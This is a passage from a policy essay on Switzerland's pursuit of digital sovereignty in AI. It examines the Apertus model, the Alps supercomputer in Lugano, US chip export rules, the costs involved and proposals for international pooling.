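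Computing capacity was in short supply. Thomas Schulthess of CSCS explains in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that a new supercomputer normally fills up gradually and is fully used only halfway through its life. Alps was full almost at once because of the AI boom, and the training of Apertus in particular. The institutes gave no figures to support their claim about what the multinationals owned, though few people would dispute it. Their comparison of Alps with the biggest companies' machines was generous to Alps. By March 2025, EPFL had conceded in its magazine that Switzerland could not compete with the United States in investment or computing.

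Wolfrum's conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. A public supercomputer lets academics train and study large models without a company's permission, which is enough for independent research. Digital sovereignty also requires that hospitals, courts and firms can use the results and rely on them for years. The institutes also did not discuss other ways for Switzerland to become less dependent, such as spreading its contracts over several foreign suppliers or adapting Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone could already download in 2023.

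The institutes did not define digital sovereignty either. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, did so two years later. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council issued report on digital sovereignty of Switzerland*, it means that the state has enough control and freedom of action in the digital world to carry out its public tasks. Under this definition, a country can buy foreign technology as long as its authorities can still do their work if a supplier drops out. The government also set up a working group to anticipate foreign and security developments that could affect the country's digital resources (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council adopts report on Switzerland's digital sovereignty*, 2025).

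### Whom the initiative set itself against

The launch release refers to multinationals and "international rivals" but names no competitor and mentions neither the United States nor China. The rivals could as easily have been foreign universities as companies.

USI was more specific a week later, saying in its notice about IDSIA's part in the initiative that the new language models should be able to compete with those of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta. All four companies are American, but USI objected to their being private. Andrea Rizzoli, IDSIA's director, said such firms dominated the field and shared little about their data and algorithms for commercial reasons, so public research had to catch up.

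Comparisons began to include China in 2025. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an efficient reasoning model, along with an account of its methods. Two months later EPFL's magazine described the United States and China as battling for supremacy, with Switzerland taking a third path based on quality and ethics. Later that year, ZHAW's *CAI contributes to Swiss Open LLM release* described the initiative's aim as reducing European dependence on closed commercial AI systems from both countries.

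That description does not fit DeepSeek well, since anyone can download its models. Martin Jaggi, who helps lead the Swiss language model project, called the DeepSeek news "encouraging" in EPFL's magazine because it suggested that a good model did not require a multinational's resources. Marcel Salathé, co-director of EPFL's AI centre, was more worried. He predicted in Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* that cheaper AI would increase demand so much that Switzerland would soon use up its computing power.

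By October 2026 the main concern was foreign control. Antoine Bosselut, one of the leaders of Apertus, warned in Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* that the developers of ChatGPT or Claude could cut Switzerland off overnight or pass all its data to the US government. He had the same concern about Chinese models.

### Control of the model

Sovereignty in AI can mean control of the models, of the computers that train and run them, or of the whole supply chain behind those computers. Of the three, Switzerland has the most control over its models.

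Something close to Bosselut's first scenario had already happened. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable its most advanced models for users outside the United States, according to *Civil Society Input* (2026), a submission by the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace to a review of the national cybersecurity strategy. ICT4Peace calls this the first export control aimed at specific AI models, and uses it to argue that Switzerland should treat its own language models as critical infrastructure. The order came on 12 June and the models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), but a hospital or ministry that relied on them could not have known in June how long the interruption would last.

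Nobody can withdraw Apertus in this way from an organisation that runs its own copy. Apertus could therefore keep a translation service or a document search running through a cut-off, but it could not replace the models that Anthropic withdrew, because it is much less capable. Jaggi told the Swiss software company ti&m in 2026 that organisations running their own copy also keep full control of their data, and that the Federal Supreme Court in Lausanne was running a pilot.

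A downloaded copy of Llama or DeepSeek gives the same protection, because its developer cannot switch it off and no data has to leave the building. Jaggi puts DeepSeek only a few months behind the best commercial models, and fully open models a few months behind DeepSeek. The danger of a cut-off is therefore a good reason to run models locally, but a weaker reason to train one in Switzerland. The stronger reasons to train one are that the developers of open-weight models may stop publishing them, and that outsiders cannot check what went into them. Some limits are easy to see, such as DeepSeek's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, but others may not be. A country that can train its own model has an alternative in either case.

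The Federal Chancellery, which coordinates the Swiss government's business, doubts that Apertus adds stability. Its spokesperson argued in Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s uphill climb to AI sovereignty*, published in November 2025, that volunteers around the world maintain open-source models, with no single company or institution responsible for them. This is largely wrong for Apertus, because a team at ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS develops it and plans two releases a year. The Chancellery's other concern, that sovereign technology needs continuous spending on equipment and staff, is harder to answer because the initiative's main grant runs out in 2028.

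### Control of the computers

Alps is in Lugano, and a Swiss public institution decides who may use it. Schulthess describes it as by far the largest computing resource in the country. It has a considerable advantage over rented computing because no foreign cloud company can raise the price or close the account.

The machine is also full, so climate scientists or chemists cannot use the hours that go to a language model. Swissinfo reported in September 2026 that Apertus uses a significant share of the available public computing capacity. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the model's community, acknowledged that the allocation is "not without debate".

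Alexander Ilic, who heads ETH Zurich's AI centre, expects Switzerland to need 20 to 100 times more computing power within ten years. If he is even roughly right, Alps will be enough for only a few years, and Switzerland will then have to buy more chips.

### Chips from the United States

American companies dominate that market. Nvidia's chips power Alps and, according to Swissinfo, 90% of the world's AI models. The launch release highlighted that Switzerland would be the first country to run a research infrastructure on Nvidia's newest superchip, but did not mention that this made the country's digital sovereignty dependent on an American supplier.

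The risk became visible in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which was to limit exports of advanced AI chips from 15 May. The rule exempted eighteen countries and territories, including Germany, France and Italy, but not Switzerland, which it placed in the second tier. Guy Parmelin, the economics minister, asked whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow Swiss development.

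*U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland's AI Potential*, a statement by the Swiss science and technology association CH++, gives the Swiss quota for 2025 to 2027 as 790 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of computing power. CH++ equated this to about 16,500 chips a year, while Swissinfo reported 16,500 for all three years. CH++ is right, because Swissinfo also equates 5,064 million units with 320,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 15,800 units per chip. At that rate the quota is almost 50,000 chips, or about 16,600 a year.

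The quota would have allowed the whole country to buy about one and a half times as many chips each year as Alps contains. CH++ calculated that the 20 largest companies would use 60% of a year's quota if each bought 500 chips. Maria Grazia Giuffreda, associate director of CSCS, said the centre had enough chips for the time being but that lasting restrictions might affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. Salathé objected that nobody could plan for the next five years without knowing whether orders would arrive.

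In April 2025 the Swiss government hired the Washington law firm Akin Gump to lobby for full access to AI chips, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. Five weeks later, and two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration abandoned the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, told its officials not to enforce it. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The American law firm O'Melveny listed Switzerland among the countries that could keep receiving chips without extra licence reviews. It is impossible to tell whether the lobbying helped, because chip companies and other governments were also protesting.

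The rule then remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. In May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the non-enforcement order was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the original restrictions were still legally in effect. BIS formally removed most of them on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

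The same new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees an unusually high risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere. Switzerland is not on the list, but the rule still affects Swiss data centres because it also covers chips anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units, equivalent to about 760 H100s. A Swiss operator of American chips therefore has to consider US law when choosing its customers.

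A chip embargo would affect Switzerland more slowly than the withdrawal of an online model, because the chips in Lugano would keep running and the loss would be felt only when they became outdated. Switzerland would then have no domestic replacement. Salathé told Swissinfo that control of the entire supply chain is "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland". Schulthess likewise says that a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous. This position is sensible but much weaker than the guarantee Wolfrum spoke of in 2023.

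### What it costs

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Alps, approximate cost | CHF 100 million |
| A machine like Alps without the order placed in 2020 | CHF 400 million |
| Electricity for 2025, as forecast in January of that year | CHF 20.7 million |
| ETH Board grant to the initiative, 2025–2028 | CHF 20 million |
| Singapore's public funding for AI projects | CHF 1.3 billion |

The first and last figures come from Swissinfo, the second and third from CSCS slides by VandeVondele and Schulthess, and the fourth from the ETH Board. ETH Zurich, EPFL and outside funders also contribute to the initiative.

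One year's electricity costs slightly more than the whole four-year grant. The forecast was for 90 gigawatt-hours, which works out to CHF 0.23 per kilowatt-hour. At that price, repeating the training of the larger Apertus, which needs five gigawatt-hours, would cost about CHF 1.15 million. *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), also puts the electricity for training at over a million francs. The ten million GPU hours pledged at the launch would use about CHF 2 million of electricity. Swissinfo's estimate that Alps and the initiative need an extra CHF 10 million a year for management and energy looks too low, unless it covers only part of the bill.

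SATW considers Switzerland fortunate to have bought its chips before the US restricted exports. The early order mattered more for its price, because it saved about CHF 300 million, while the planned quota never took effect. The next machine will not have that discount. The low end of Ilic's forecast is equivalent to 20 Alps machines, which would cost CHF 8 billion at CHF 400 million each. Newer chips will provide more computing power for the money, but even a tenth of that sum, CHF 800 million, would be 40 times the present grant.

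Singapore's budget is about eleven times the cost of Alps and the grant together, but this somewhat overstates the difference because the budget covers many kinds of AI projects. The gap with American companies is much larger. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026). Its operating costs were therefore about $190 million a day, while Alps cost about $123 million altogether. Much of Anthropic's money goes on serving customers, which the Swiss initiative hardly does, but no plausible increase in Swiss research funding would close the gap.

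### A modest effort or a shared one

Salathé wants much larger public investment, which he expects would attract private money, and criticises the government for cutting research budgets instead. Ilic also wants more spending. Both help run centres that could benefit, though their estimates of demand may still be right.

SATW makes a more modest case, with Andreas Krause of the initiative's steering committee as its expert. It accepts that Apertus is far behind competitors with vastly more money, but argues that the project is worthwhile because it lets researchers study the technology directly and gives students a rare chance to work on a modern model. These benefits do not depend on Apertus catching up. A country with people who know how to train a model would also be better prepared if it lost access to foreign models. The weakness is that these people can leave for companies such as OpenAI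 and Anthropic, which both have offices in Zurich.

Others want countries to pool their efforts. David Shrier and Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London propose a "federation of sovereign AIs", in which countries share data, infrastructure and research. Faisal argues that only the United States and China can currently build AI systems from scratch. A group of researchers in Britain has a similar plan called "Airbus for AI", after the aircraft maker that European states created to compete with American industry. Joshua Tan, who helped start it, says that no country can compete alone with the large technology companies. Jaggi also sees a need for countries to share expensive GPU time.

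The proposals leave open who would pay, who would get the machines first, and whether a partner could withdraw in a crisis. A country that relies on a shared system replaces some of its dependence on American companies with dependence on its partners.

Scientific computing already works this way to some extent. A Swiss astrophysics project won 22 million GPU hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that a group of European countries runs together. This was the largest allocation in Europe, according to VandeVondele's slides. It is more than twice what the Swiss AI Initiative pledged at its launch, though LUMI uses different chips, made by AMD, which is also an American company.
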